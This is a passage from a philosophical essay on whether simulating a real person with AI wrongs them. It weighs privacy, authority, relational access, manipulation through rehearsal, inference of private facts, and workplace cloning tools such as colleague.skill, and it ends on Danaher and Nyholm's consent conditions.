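The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argued in 2015 that the right to privacy protects people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves. A woman may joke with her friends about things she would never mention to her boss, and she needs some control over who learns what in order to keep these relationships distinct. Applied to simulation, the argument would run as follows:

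1. People have a strong interest in controlling, to a reasonable degree, how they present themselves to others.
2. This interest is strong enough to give others a duty not to take that control away without good reason.
3. A simulation presents its target to someone in a way the target did not choose.
4. So simulating people without their permission, and without a good reason, wrongs them.

de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, defends a similar view about realistic video and audio. She begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that one should never treat people merely as means. But disregarding someone's will is common to many wrongs, and she wants to explain what is special about this one. For that she turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people don't merely have bodies but are bodies. Other people know us through our faces and voices, so a realistic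 fake interferes with the process by which we acquire a social identity. One woman who found herself in a pornographic deepfake said that she desperately wanted to say, "That's not me!"

de Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation. Others may not manipulate digital data of someone's face or voice to produce highly realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to. She adds that this doesn't entitle people to decide everything about how others represent them online.

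Her argument doesn't fit Tom's case well. He copied neither Ruth's face nor her voice, and the simulation had no effect on how people see her. Kirkpatrick makes the second point against several accounts of this type, which he thinks explain why distributing a deepfake is wrong but not why making one is. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, who defend one such account, accept this consequence and don't think it's obvious that someone who makes deepfake pornography and keeps it entirely to himself does anything inherently wrong.

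One could reply that Tom himself is an audience, since he now has a good idea of what Ruth would think of those novels. This reply would have some force if he had asked the simulation about her marriage, because he would have got around her decision about how much to tell a former pupil. But that complaint would be about exposure, and it has little force when the simulation gives the kind of opinions Ruth publishes every month.

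### Copying part of a person

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call such simulations "digital duplicates" and think they copy part of a person, not just data about them. On their view, people's identities consist at least partly of their memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, as well as their looks and voices. A duplicate copies some of these and uses them in a system that acts partly on its own. If people have a claim over the parts of themselves, Tom needed Ruth's permission. This argument could apply even if nobody else ever sees the simulation.

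But the word "part" has two meanings here. Ruth's kidney is a part of her, and she has a claim against anyone who would take it, but not against her twin for having one just like it. Her dry humor is a part of her in a different sense, as a pattern that other people can share without her losing any of it. Ruth's daughter may have picked it up, just as a longtime student of Seligman's may have picked up his way of thinking, and neither needed permission. If copying a pattern is wrong, it must be for some reason beyond its being a part of someone.

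Karpus and Strasser consider an objection to simulation that would be convincing if the technology were very different. It draws on Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that scans a traveler's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica elsewhere, with the same memories, desires and intentions. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters in survival is that a person's psychology continues. That psychology may continue only in part, so a replica could carry on part of a person. Karpus and Strasser ask whether the original person would then have special rights over the replica's creation.

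Tom made a model that predicts how Ruth's columns would go on. Its only information about her life is what she chose to print, and it isn't carrying out any of her plans. She surely should have had a say if he had made something that partly continued her life, but this model doesn't do that.

The argument also implies that people have a stronger claim against a faithful simulation than against a crude one, because the crude one copies less of them. Many people would object more to the crude one, so being copied can't be their only complaint.

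### Being someone else's puppet

A different complaint is that the operator makes the target speak. de Ruiter writes that the maker of a non-consensual pornographic deepfake controls the other person "as other", by deciding what she will appear to say and do. Regina Rini and Leah Cohen, in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), discuss pornography that combines parts of different women into "pliable characters" who cannot consent to anything. Kirkpatrick develops this idea into an argument that could apply to a private simulation:

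1. People have an interest in being the only author of what is said and done as them.
2. A simulation produces words as the target that the target did not author.
3. Producing such words usurps the target's authority, even if it deceives and harms nobody.
4. So producing them without the target's permission is a wrong.

Kirkpatrick supports the claim about usurped authority with the example of a forged check. Suppose Ann owes Ben £50 and means to pay him. Before she can, Ben steals her checkbook, forges a check for £50 and cashes it. He gets only what she owes him, but he has clearly wronged her, because only she had the authority to make the payment. Kirkpatrick thinks Ben would have wronged her even if he had died before cashing the check. By analogy, he argues, a simulation can be wrong even if it is accurate. Labeling it as a simulation doesn't help either, since admitting to a forgery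 doesn't make the forgery permissible.

The analogy works for simulations that act in someone's name, such as a program that answers a woman's email as her without her knowledge, but much less well for labeled simulations. A signature on a check can move money, and Ben was trying to use Ann's power to do that. If he had copied her signature onto a sheet of paper marked "not a check", he wouldn't have been trying to use that power. Tom's banner has much the same effect. His chatbot can't recommend a novel on Ruth's behalf, and he doesn't pretend that it can.

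Kirkpatrick's exceptions raise the same problem. He thinks a hobbyist may paint a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph, partly because the painting isn't presented as something the celebrity did. But a clearly labeled simulation isn't presented that way either. He answers that a deepfake uses the person's face and voice as raw material, which he calls "algorithmic conscription", whereas a painter interprets them. This explains how the two differ, but not why using someone as raw material wrongs them if it harms nobody and isn't presented as something they did.

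To fill this gap, Kirkpatrick relies on the philosopher David Owens, who holds that people value authority over certain things for its own sake. For example, homeowners want to decide who may enter their homes, even if an uninvited visitor would do no damage. This may well be true, but it doesn't settle how far anyone's authority extends. Ruth might also like authority over who daydreams about her, but wanting it doesn't show that she has it.

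The puppet argument is weaker when a simulation is accurate, because an accurate simulation of Ruth would disagree with Tom whenever Ruth herself would, while a puppet says whatever the puppeteer wants. The argument better fits the *Star Trek* episode in Young's title, in which a lonely engineer, Reginald Barclay, creates interactive copies of his colleagues and rewrites their personalities to suit his fantasies. One of them is a sexualized version of the ship's counselor.

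But even an accurate simulation takes away its target's decision about whether to talk. The real Ruth can decline or end a conversation, but if the simulated Ruth says goodbye, Tom can start her again. Young calls what Tom gains "relational access". A simulation offers interactions that would otherwise require the people themselves, whereas watching people only allows observation and profiling them only allows inference. Relational access is the most promising basis for a claim in Tom's case, because Ruth normally decides whether Tom gets to discuss a novel with her.

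But Young also says that the target is absent from the conversation. Ruth lost no time and did not have to put up with Tom's company. He gained something he would ordinarily need her agreement to get, but it doesn't follow that he took it from her.

### The imagined conversation

One objection to all of these arguments is that people constantly simulate one another without a computer. They rehearse difficult conversations, do impressions of their relatives and ask themselves what a dead parent would have advised. These imagined people can respond and say new things. A man who has been married for forty years may imagine his wife's replies more accurately than any chatbot could, and he can do so every day without asking her permission.

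Ruth has no claim against her husband, Tom, imagining conversations with her. He can't always help hearing her voice in his head. He also has to imagine how she would react to things to be considerate toward her, so a duty not to simulate her in his head would make him a worse husband. If he may imagine a conversation with her, anyone who thinks he wronged her by simulating the same conversation on his laptop has to explain why using the laptop makes a difference.

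Öhman poses this problem for deepfakes as the "pervert's dilemma". Many people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone, even in complete secrecy, but normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about them. Yet if nobody can discover or share the deepfake, it is hard to find a relevant difference between the two. Öhman finds one at the level of society, where he argues that deepfake pornography is part of a system that degrades women, whereas sexual fantasies in general are not. He accepts that a single secret deepfake, considered on its own, is no worse than a fantasy.

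Kirkpatrick objects that a secret pornographic deepfake would also wrong a rich, straight, white Western man. Even if Öhman is right, his solution wouldn't give Ruth a claim. Öhman locates the wrong in the practice, so it is not clear that a man who makes one secret deepfake owes anything to the woman it shows. There is also no comparable practice of degrading newspaper columnists with chatbots.

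Danaher and Nyholm discuss a less intimate example, in which a man paints a picture of his boss, pins it to his bedroom door and throws darts at it. They ask why, if he may do that, he shouldn't make a digital duplicate of his boss for much the same purpose. They reply that the duplicate would be difficult to keep private, that making it would require more personal data, and that functionally recreating someone's identity is different in kind from throwing darts at a picture. In Tom's case, the simulation stays private and the data come from published columns, so only the third reply could apply. There are several possible explanations for this supposed difference in kind.

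The fidelity of a simulation can't explain why it would wrong a person who is not otherwise harmed. If Ruth's sister can predict her perfectly and a colleague always gets her wrong, the sister doesn't owe her more for that reason. Fidelity matters because an accurate simulation may reveal things about Ruth, but an observant sister may reveal them too.

Persistence doesn't explain it either. Tom could write an imaginary conversation with Ruth in a notebook, and it might outlast both of them. The notebook also exists outside Tom's mind, which is a problem for Kirkpatrick and Young, who both stress that a simulation differs from a fantasy in this way. Young adds that a simulation responds to its user. An imagined Ruth does that too, though the notebook doesn't. Only the combination of existing outside the mind and responding is new, and it isn't clear why two features that are harmless separately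 should together give Ruth a claim.

A more important difference is that a simulation can be copied and given to strangers. People usually learn to predict someone by spending time with them, and they can't fully pass that ability on to a stranger. A file can give it to thousands of people who have never met the person simulated. This is a good reason to object to sharing a simulation, and it may also be a reason to object to keeping one, because someone could steal it. People can have a claim against being put at risk even if nothing happens, as they do against a drunk driver who gets home safely. Öhman rules out this risk by stipulation, but it exists for any simulation kept on a real laptop.

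That risk depends on what the simulation could reveal or be made to do. It is close to zero for a model of Ruth's literary opinions that lasts one evening, but a model of a private person trained on thousands of intimate messages could create enough risk to justify a claim by itself.

The lack of a human mind in control doesn't seem to give Ruth a claim against Tom's simulation of her. When Tom imagines Ruth, he makes up her side of the conversation, so she can't say anything he couldn't have thought of. A model doesn't have this limit. Kirkpatrick relies on a similar difference when he contrasts a painter's interpretation with an algorithm's processing. But suppose Tom instead pays an actor to read all the columns and improvise as Ruth for an evening. A human mind now interprets her throughout, and Tom still hears replies he couldn't have invented. If this is permissible, it is hard to see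 how she has a claim against a machine that does the same for him. If it isn't, the absence of a human mind can't be what made the machine objectionable. The absence matters more in large-scale simulation, since an actor gets tired and may refuse to play a cruel scene.

A better reply to the objection is that people may be free to imagine others because nobody should have authority over another person's thoughts. A duty not to imagine Ruth would give her that authority over Tom. On this view, she could have an interest in not being simulated anywhere, but others could have a duty to respect it only outside their own minds. The freedom to imagine people would then be compatible with a claim against being simulated on a computer. But one would still have to show that the interest is strong enough to support a duty.

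### Whether copies make people less valuable

Someone might look for such an interest in how copies affect the value others place on the original. A digital copy could make a person easier to replace, which a fantasy rarely does. Danaher and Nyholm raise this worry in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024) and distinguish two kinds of scarcity. People are instrumentally scarce because they can serve only so many purposes at once. Ruth, for example, can't discuss novels with a thousand former pupils on the same evening. People are intrinsically scarce because each is a unique individual with their own experiences. Even an identical conjoined twin who had seen and done much the same things could not replace Ruth if she died.

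Danaher and Nyholm think duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity, but that the effect on a person's value could vary greatly. A teacher whose duplicate helped thousands more pupils might do more good than before, though too many copies could make each one worth less. They don't think duplicates affect intrinsic scarcity, except perhaps by increasing it.

In *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024), Lundgren reads them as arguing that duplication makes the real person less valuable, at least at first sight, and he finds no support for this claim. But they think intrinsic scarcity survives duplication, so their distinction supports a narrower worry than the one he rejects.

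In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) note that people can maintain only a limited number of relationships, and that limited time and attention also restrict how deep those relationships can be. A duplicate could let many more people interact with something like Ruth. But they think a close relationship is valuable in itself because both people experience it, so the duplicate couldn't directly deepen any of her friendships. A friend who talks to it isn't sharing anything with Ruth. It might give her more time for her friends, though, by handling her routine conversations.

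The debate that Lange extends to groups suggests that copies of an individual threaten the person's usefulness more than their irreplaceability. Losing some usefulness doesn't give a person a claim. If another excellent teacher moves to Ruth's town, Ruth becomes less scarce and some people may value her less, but the new teacher hasn't wronged her. Besides, a single copy that Tom deletes after one evening doesn't make her noticeably less scarce.

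### What the familiar claims leave over

If neither copying nor imitation is wrong in itself, perhaps there is no separate claim against being simulated. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued something similar about privacy in 1975. Suppose a man keeps a picture locked in a safe, and someone looks at it through the wall with an X-ray device. Thomson thought this violates the man's right, as the picture's owner, that others not look at it without permission. She thought eavesdropping on him violates one of his rights over his own person. In her view, the right to privacy is a cluster of such rights, and one can explain why each violation is wrong without mentioning privacy.

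One could likewise be a reductionist about simulation and think the claim against it is only a bundle of familiar claims. If Tom had passed off the chatbot's reviews as Ruth's, he would have deceived his readers, and if the reviews had made her look foolish, he might have defamed her. Selling them would have exploited her reputation. If he had trained the model on her private letters, he would arguably have betrayed her confidence, since she wrote them for him to read, not to train a model. But he did none of these things, so a reductionist would conclude that he didn't wrong her.

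Kirkpatrick similarly tests Öhman's secret deepfake against a well-known list of four privacy wrongs. The man didn't intrude on the woman's private life, because she had posted the pictures herself. He revealed no private facts, and he didn't give the public a false impression of her, because nobody else saw the deepfake. The fourth wrong is using someone's likeness for one's own advantage, and Kirkpatrick doubts that it applies, since people make many deepfakes to harass others or amuse themselves. He concludes that the woman's authority over her image explains the wrong, and that privacy doesn't. A reductionist could accept all his points about privacy and conclude instead that the man didn't wrong her.

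Kirkpatrick too quickly dismisses the familiar complaint that a man who makes pornography of a woman for his own pleasure is using her. The man gets something he wants from her likeness, so this complaint may account for much of the intuition that Kirkpatrick wants to explain by authority.

Young uses another *Star Trek* story to try to identify what existing accounts leave unexplained. Geordi La Forge, the ship's chief engineer, asks the computer to simulate Leah Brahms, an expert he has never met, to help him solve a technical problem. The simulation draws on more than her technical records, and he becomes infatuated with it. When the real Brahms comes aboard, he expects her to be like the simulation, and she is furious when she finds the program. Young grants that existing accounts explain much of what went wrong. La Forge used professional information for something intimate, and the simulation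 did things in her likeness that she never chose to do. Young thinks relational access is a further concern.

But Brahms also had to deal with a colleague who had formed expectations about her from a machine, whereas Tom treated Ruth just as before.

Thomson's theory leaves room for a claim against simulation. She thought that people have many minor rights over their own persons, including a right not to be looked at, which they constantly waive without noticing. A right not to be simulated could be another, and her view that privacy is a cluster of rights doesn't rule it out. But she also held that nobody has a right that others not know a given fact about them, though how someone learns the fact or what they do with it can violate a person's rights. If Tom can work out Ruth's opinion of a novel by reading her columns carefully, he doesn't wrong her by knowing it.

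Ruth's remaining interest is in deciding whether to be available for conversation, even through a stand-in. This might give her a claim, but a very weak one. It might be a reason for Tom to ask her first, but almost any decent purpose would outweigh it. Young likewise thinks such a claim may be very weak and easy to outweigh. One could also reasonably hold that she has no claim, and that asking her would merely have been courteous.

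Few real simulations are as innocent as Tom's. A man who builds a chatbot of his ex-girlfriend from years of private messages is using words she wrote to someone she trusted. He will probably ask it about things she chose not to tell him, and he may adjust it to produce messages forgiving him. If he keeps it on his phone, anyone who gets hold of the phone can question it. She can object to all of this without showing that simulation is wrong in itself.

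## Being predicted, rehearsed against and replaced

Tom's evening with the simulated Ruth was harmless partly because he did nothing with what he learned. Suppose he then writes a novel and wants her to review it. He tries forty versions of his covering letter on the simulation, finds that its replies are warmer when he makes fun of himself, and sends the real Ruth the version that worked best. The simulation is still private, labeled and accurate, everything in the letter is true, and he hasn't changed how anyone sees her. If she has a complaint, it is that he has gained power over her without her knowledge.

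### Practicing on a simulation

McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss this kind of rehearsal using a chess match, a job interview and a first date. Chess is the least troubling case, because serious players already study their opponents' past games and hardly anyone thinks this is unfair. The games are public, and the opponents knew when they played that rivals would study them. Studying them is also hard work, because a player has to guess from old games what the opponent would do in a new position.

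A player with a model that predicts an opponent's moves can set up any position, see how the simulated opponent responds, take back a move that fails and try another. The player can also run a chess engine stronger than any human against the model to find weaknesses that no person would have thought to test. McIlroy-Young and colleagues leave open whether this works better than ordinary preparation. If it does, they worry about players who have no such model of their opponents. But a tournament could deal with that by giving everyone the models or banning them, and chess players have already agreed to face someone who is trying to beat them.

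An interviewer hasn't agreed to anything like that. An applicant with a simulation of him could find out which parts of her career to stress and whether he responds better to boasting or modesty. She might also learn that he loves baseball, owns two dogs and went through a difficult divorce. Some of this helps them both, as when he needs someone who can manage a budget and she knows to mention that she can. But knowing about his dogs only helps her get around his judgment of her merits.

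People have long prepared for encounters with one another. Presidential candidates rehearse debates against a stand-in for their opponent, and a nervous man may ask a woman's friend what to talk about on a first date. If that is acceptable, what changes when someone prepares by simulating the other person with AI?

People ordinarily find out what works on someone by trying it on them. The other person can notice, take offense or leave, and learns something about the person trying it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a simulation removes this shared risk. They compare it to *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives the same day repeatedly and uses what he learns to court a woman. A man with a simulation of his date can tell it a joke, see the joke fail and restart. He may fail ninety-nine times in the simulation, but his date hears only the attempt that worked. Consulting her friend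 would help him much less, because the friend would lose patience long before that and might warn her.

This is a good basis for a claim against manipulation, but not against every rehearsal. Someone who practices breaking bad news to a friend, so as to hurt her less, uses the same method and wrongs nobody. A useful test is whether the preparation would still work if the other person knew about it. The friend would probably be touched, whereas Ruth would probably discount Tom's letter if she knew about the other thirty-nine.

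Rehearsing against a simulation of someone is more worrying when an institution does it. An employer with years of a woman's emails could test salary offers on a simulation of her until it found the lowest one she would accept, while she has no comparable model of the employer. Simulations have often been wrong about individuals, so the employer might well get the number wrong. But it negotiates with thousands of people, so it can profit from a method only slightly better than guessing.

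### Inferring what someone chose not to say

A simulation can also reveal facts that its target has kept private. The philosophical dispute about this began with simpler software. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed, without telling those people, and alerted the user if someone seemed to be in distress. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but many people were furious, and nine days after the launch it took the app offline permanently.

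Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that public information can still be covered by a right to privacy:

1. People have a right to privacy over information they hold in private, unless they waive it.
2. Nobody can waive a right unintentionally.
3. People who publish one fact often don't realize that it reveals another, so they don't intend to publish the other.
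4. So their right still covers the second fact, even though others can work it out.

Rumbold and Wilson give the example of Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't know that it reveals a rare genetic disorder, which she wants to keep private. A researcher identifies the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. Judith Jarvis Thomson's view implies that Annabel gave up her privacy over anything her DNA reveals. Rumbold and Wilson think the researcher violates her right to privacy.

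They accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set out to deduce her disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody. But they add that people have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing. The duty covers only what someone has reason to think the other person wanted to keep private, and other considerations can outweigh it.

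In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the opposite view, that people who obtain information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Jones keeps telling his neighbor Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this type of truck tend to vote Republican. He infers that Jones does too, though Jones would rather he didn't know. Mainz finds it hard to see how this could violate Jones's right to privacy, since every step was legitimate.

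Mainz also questions the second premise, because on some accounts consenting is a way of communicating, and people can communicate more than they mean to. And he thinks Rumbold and Wilson's view is too demanding. On their view, if Tim already knew how trucks and votes were connected and couldn't stop himself from drawing the conclusion, he would have some obligation to look away from the truck or cover his ears.

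That last objection is a good one against duties about people's private thoughts, but it has little force against a duty not to run a simulation, because nobody runs one involuntarily and it is easy not to. The truck case is harder to answer, because Tim uses a computer and still seems to do nothing wrong. But the stakes are low, and most neighbors could have made the same guess. If Tim had instead used his model to infer that Jones was thinking about suicide, he would have been doing roughly what Radar did, and far more people would think Jones had a complaint.

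The two views differ about a man who asks a simulation of his ex-girlfriend why she really left. On Mainz's principle, he may infer whatever he can from her messages because she sent them to him willingly. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, which seems better here, he may not, because he has every reason to think she didn't want him to know.

But even their right doesn't cover judgments of character, because whether someone is wise or modest is for others to decide and isn't a private fact. How Ruth responds to self-mockery seems closer to her character than to a secret. So a right over inferred information would protect Annabel's diagnosis but wouldn't protect Ruth from Tom's letter. A claim against rehearsal therefore has to rest on manipulation.

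### What models have inferred from text

Recent experiments show that models can often work out who wrote something. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The team removed everything that directly identified them and asked an AI agent with web access who they were. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The team also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to identify nine of them, based on the team's manual checks.

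Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names are easier to identify than most, so 67% is probably too high for careful users. They also don't think the agent did anything a skilled investigator couldn't. The difference is that the agent cost only a few dollars per person. Most people who write under a pseudonym have been safe because nobody would spend hours finding them.

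Writing style alone may be enough to identify someone. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished column, according to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she reports that it also recognized her from her writing from high school. Piper has published a lot, but a little-known blogger got a similar result with his own writing in *Claude knows who you are*. These are anecdotes, and the ability doesn't seem to improve with every model. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* noticed a decline from Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples.

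Models are less reliable about personal traits. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared what a model could infer about 212 people in India from their ChatGPT conversations, Google searches and YouTube histories. It used the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases and is 1 for perfect results. The ChatGPT conversations gave the best results for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52), while the Google and YouTube data were better for gender, religion and income. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 artificial conversations about mental health, but not all of them were right. Its first guess about how often someone got social or emotional support was correct only 39.6% of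 the time.

Identifying an author can make a simulation of them much more revealing. Suppose a woman writes about her divorce under a pseudonym. If a model connects those posts to her name, her ex-husband can add them to a simulation of her, so that its answers about the marriage are based on what she wrote instead of guesses.

### Turning coworkers into software

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also imagined a tutoring company whose owner builds a simulation of an especially popular tutor to fill in when she is ill. If customers like the simulation as much as her, the owner may wonder why the company still needs her, and then why it needs the other tutors. Automation usually replaces people who do generic tasks with generic machines, but this tutor would lose her job to a machine valued for copying what is distinctive about her.

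On March 30, 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, a free tool that made something like this easy to try. He had built it in four hours. A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when it needs them. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes in a coworker's chat logs, emails, work documents and screenshots, along with a short description from the user. From these it writes two main files, one on how the person works, such as what they check first when reviewing code, and one on how they communicate and deal with people. If the result seems wrong, the user can type something like "he would not say that", and the system revises the file. The system simulates the coworker through prompting, without training a model.

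Zhou has described a serious aim for the project, which was to keep the knowledge a team loses when someone leaves, but it is easy to take for a parody. Its slogan promised to turn "cold farewells into warm skills", and Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that the project spread as a meme among young Chinese workers who were anxious about their jobs. People soon made skills of their bosses, former partners, Steve Jobs and the Buddha. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the skills faithfully reproduce anyone or improve anyone's work. They write that responsible use requires people's explicit participation and must not be mandatory.

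Some employers were already doing similar things in earnest. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong province where an AI messaged staff and introduced itself as the "digital avatar" of a man who had resigned. It answered routine questions, organized spreadsheets and sent calendar invitations. The man had consented, and a source at the company admitted that the avatar wasn't as smart as he was.

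*When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* (Luo, Tang and Han) describes the worse experience of a former video editor it calls Li Yao. Nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her that her old company was still using her voice, cloned with AI, in advertisements. She now spends her evenings looking through short videos for the advertisements so that she can report them, but new versions soon replace the ones that platforms delete. In the United States, Meta began collecting its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks in April to train AI agents, at a time of mass layoffs. The employees objected, even though that data needn't produce a simulation of any one person.

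Within a week of colleague.skill's success, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. "Distillation" usually means training a small model to copy a larger one, and Chinese workers have borrowed the word for copying people. Workers whose company demands that they write down their expertise can run the document through Deng's tool before handing it over. The tool removes the useful parts, leaves something that looks professional, and saves the original for the worker. Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tried it on editorial advice about opening a feature with a character in the middle of an action. The tool's version said that openings can take different forms.

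One can sympathize with Deng, but this defense has limits. It does nothing about the chat logs a company already has, and the worker's colleagues may also need the document that the tool has emptied.

### Chen's "rights mirage"

Yang Chen, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (2026) that employees seem to have many legal protections against being copied but have little real control. Chen calls this a "rights mirage" and goes through the possible protections one by one.

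Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, which may not include an employer reading its own chat system. Data protection law is fragmented and uneven. Copyright and trade secret law often favor employers. An employer usually owns the copyright in what employees write at work. Trade secret law lets workers take their general skill and experience to the next job, but this doesn't obviously stop the old employer from keeping a copy. The right of publicity rarely covers how an ordinary person works. Julia Angwin could sue because Grammarly put her name on a product, whereas an accountant's clone might only be used internally. Under contract law, employers can use their greater bargaining power to obtain workers' formal consent.

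The argument is most convincing for the United States. Workers in China have somewhat more legal protection, at least on paper. Wang Tianyu, a labor law scholar quoted by Luo and colleagues, thinks an AI imitation of someone's voice or way of speaking may infringe that person's personality rights if the public can recognize them. Chinese law also requires employers to show that processing employees' data is necessary for managing staff, and experts disagree about whether an AI clone of a former employee could meet that requirement.

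But a right is of little use to people who can't show that anyone has breached it. Yu Zehui, a lawyer in Beijing, told Luo and colleagues that many companies won't admit to training a model on a particular employee's data. Employees who leave also lose access to the systems that hold the evidence. Li Yao could hear her own voice, but a former engineer has no comparable way to discover that her old team's software now reviews code as she did.

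Chen also argues that copying workers can have harmful effects that employers don't fully take into account. Workers may resist, share less of what they know, and put less effort into learning. Deng's tool, which makes companies' own records worse, is a small example. Chen proposes notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance, rather than a ban.

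### What employers have always kept

An employer could reply that none of this is new. Companies have always paid experienced workers to train their successors, and have kept the manuals, templates and client files they paid employees to write. A software engineer in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that his team had put its security checks into AI skills, which he said preserved the team's experience without copying any particular person. The employer could add that if a company can ask a departing engineer to write down what she checks in a code review, it should also be able to use software to extract the same list from comments she wrote at work.

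The reply is right about the list. The list isn't even a simulation of her, because nobody who uses it is trying to produce what she would say. Colleague.skill keeps its file on how someone works separate from its file on how they communicate, and users can run either one alone. An employer has a good case for keeping much of the work file, but a much weaker case for keeping the communication file, since it rarely needs her jokes or her way of saying no.

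Losing a job doesn't give someone a claim against being simulated. The other tutors at the tutoring company may also lose their jobs to the simulation, though nobody has simulated them. They may deserve severance pay or retraining, but so would workers replaced by any other machine. The popular tutor can also complain that her employer used her own way of teaching to replace her.

The employer's reply also leaves out what workers used to take with them when they left, some of which the law has long protected. In American law, for example, an employer that wants to stop a former employee from working for a competitor has to be protecting something beyond its wish to avoid competition, such as confidential information or customer relationships, according to the Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced*. A good clone doesn't stop the engineer from working elsewhere, but it takes away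 the part of her bargaining power that came from her judgment leaving when she did.

A talented trainee could also reduce the engineer's bargaining power, so losing it isn't a wrong in itself. But if she trains her successor, she knows what she is doing and can ask for a raise first. When her employer builds a clone from five years of her chat messages, it uses everyday work messages for a purpose that neither of them had in mind when they agreed on her salary. Yu similarly argues that a contract clause giving a company an employee's work products doesn't automatically let it train AI on her personal information or personality indefinitely.

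Employers can fairly claim much of what workers have taught them, but that doesn't entitle them to build a simulation of a worker without telling her and giving her a chance to bargain over it. Notice is the most useful of Chen's remedies, because a worker who doesn't know about the simulation can't use any of the others. Compensation is harder. Wang proposes "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value that AI produces from their skills. But it isn't obvious how to divide the value of a file built from a whole team's conversations, which is one reason to let workers negotiate as a group.

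Giving workers notice won't help much if they can't afford to refuse. An intern whom Luo and colleagues call Xu Kejia took a job writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology company and found that her real task was to teach an AI to write them. She knew what the work was for and thought people like her might be the first it made obsolete.

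## What consent can and cannot settle

Daniel Dennett agreed to let a team build a chatbot of him, but he seems not to have thought consent was enough. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called for laws against creating or passing along "counterfeit people", by which he meant any AI that can pass for a human being, whether or not it imitates a particular person.

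His reasons mostly concern the people who meet the counterfeits. He feared they would stop trusting one another, and that whoever controlled the counterfeits could play on their fears and talk them into almost anything. He also pointed out that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. He wanted AI systems to carry a watermark about as hard to defeat as the pattern that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled it. He also wanted developers to be liable for any misuse of their products.

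The target's consent makes little difference to this argument. If Martin Seligman licensed a chatbot that could pass for him on the telephone, it would fool callers just as well as an unlicensed one. A chatbot that everyone knows is a chatbot isn't really a counterfeit, which may be why Dennett didn't mind one of himself.

### Five conditions for a permissible simulation

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm replied in 2024 with a principle that they hoped most people could accept, whatever their other moral views. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, break it into five conditions:

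- The target gives informed consent to the creation of the simulation and to its continuing use.
- Making and using it has some positive value, even if very little.
- The people who deal with it know that it is a simulation.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person to be there.

The consent condition is demanding. Targets must know who is copying them and why, and must be able to try the simulation before anyone else does. They can veto its use or withdraw consent later, and they must be asked again if the plans change. The value condition is easy to meet, since amusement on a lonely evening is enough. The last condition rules out, for example, sending a simulation to chat with one's wife after work. Danaher and Nyholm expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard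 to destroy.

They offer the five conditions as sufficient, not necessary. A simulation that meets them all is permissible, but one that fails a condition isn't necessarily wrong. Similarly, a ticket is enough to get someone into a concert, but the drummer can enter without one. Tom's simulation of Ruth fails the first condition, so the principle leaves open whether he wronged her.

An essay in Tech Policy Press misses this when it summarizes the consent condition as meaning that nobody may duplicate a person without authorization. Danaher and Nyholm partly invite the mistake, because they also suggest that a simulation becomes more impermissible the further it falls short of the conditions. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

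The principle is a good answer to anyone who thinks all simulations of people are wrong. It is a weaker answer to Dennett, because someone can support a ban without believing that, just as they can support speed limits that forbid some safe driving. If simulations usually escape their makers' control, as Danaher and Nyholm fear they might, Dennett could accept the principle and still want the ban. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher admits to sharing fears like Dennett's but suspects they are partly about losing a competitive advantage. Perhaps they are, but the danger could still be real.

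### Weighing harm by context

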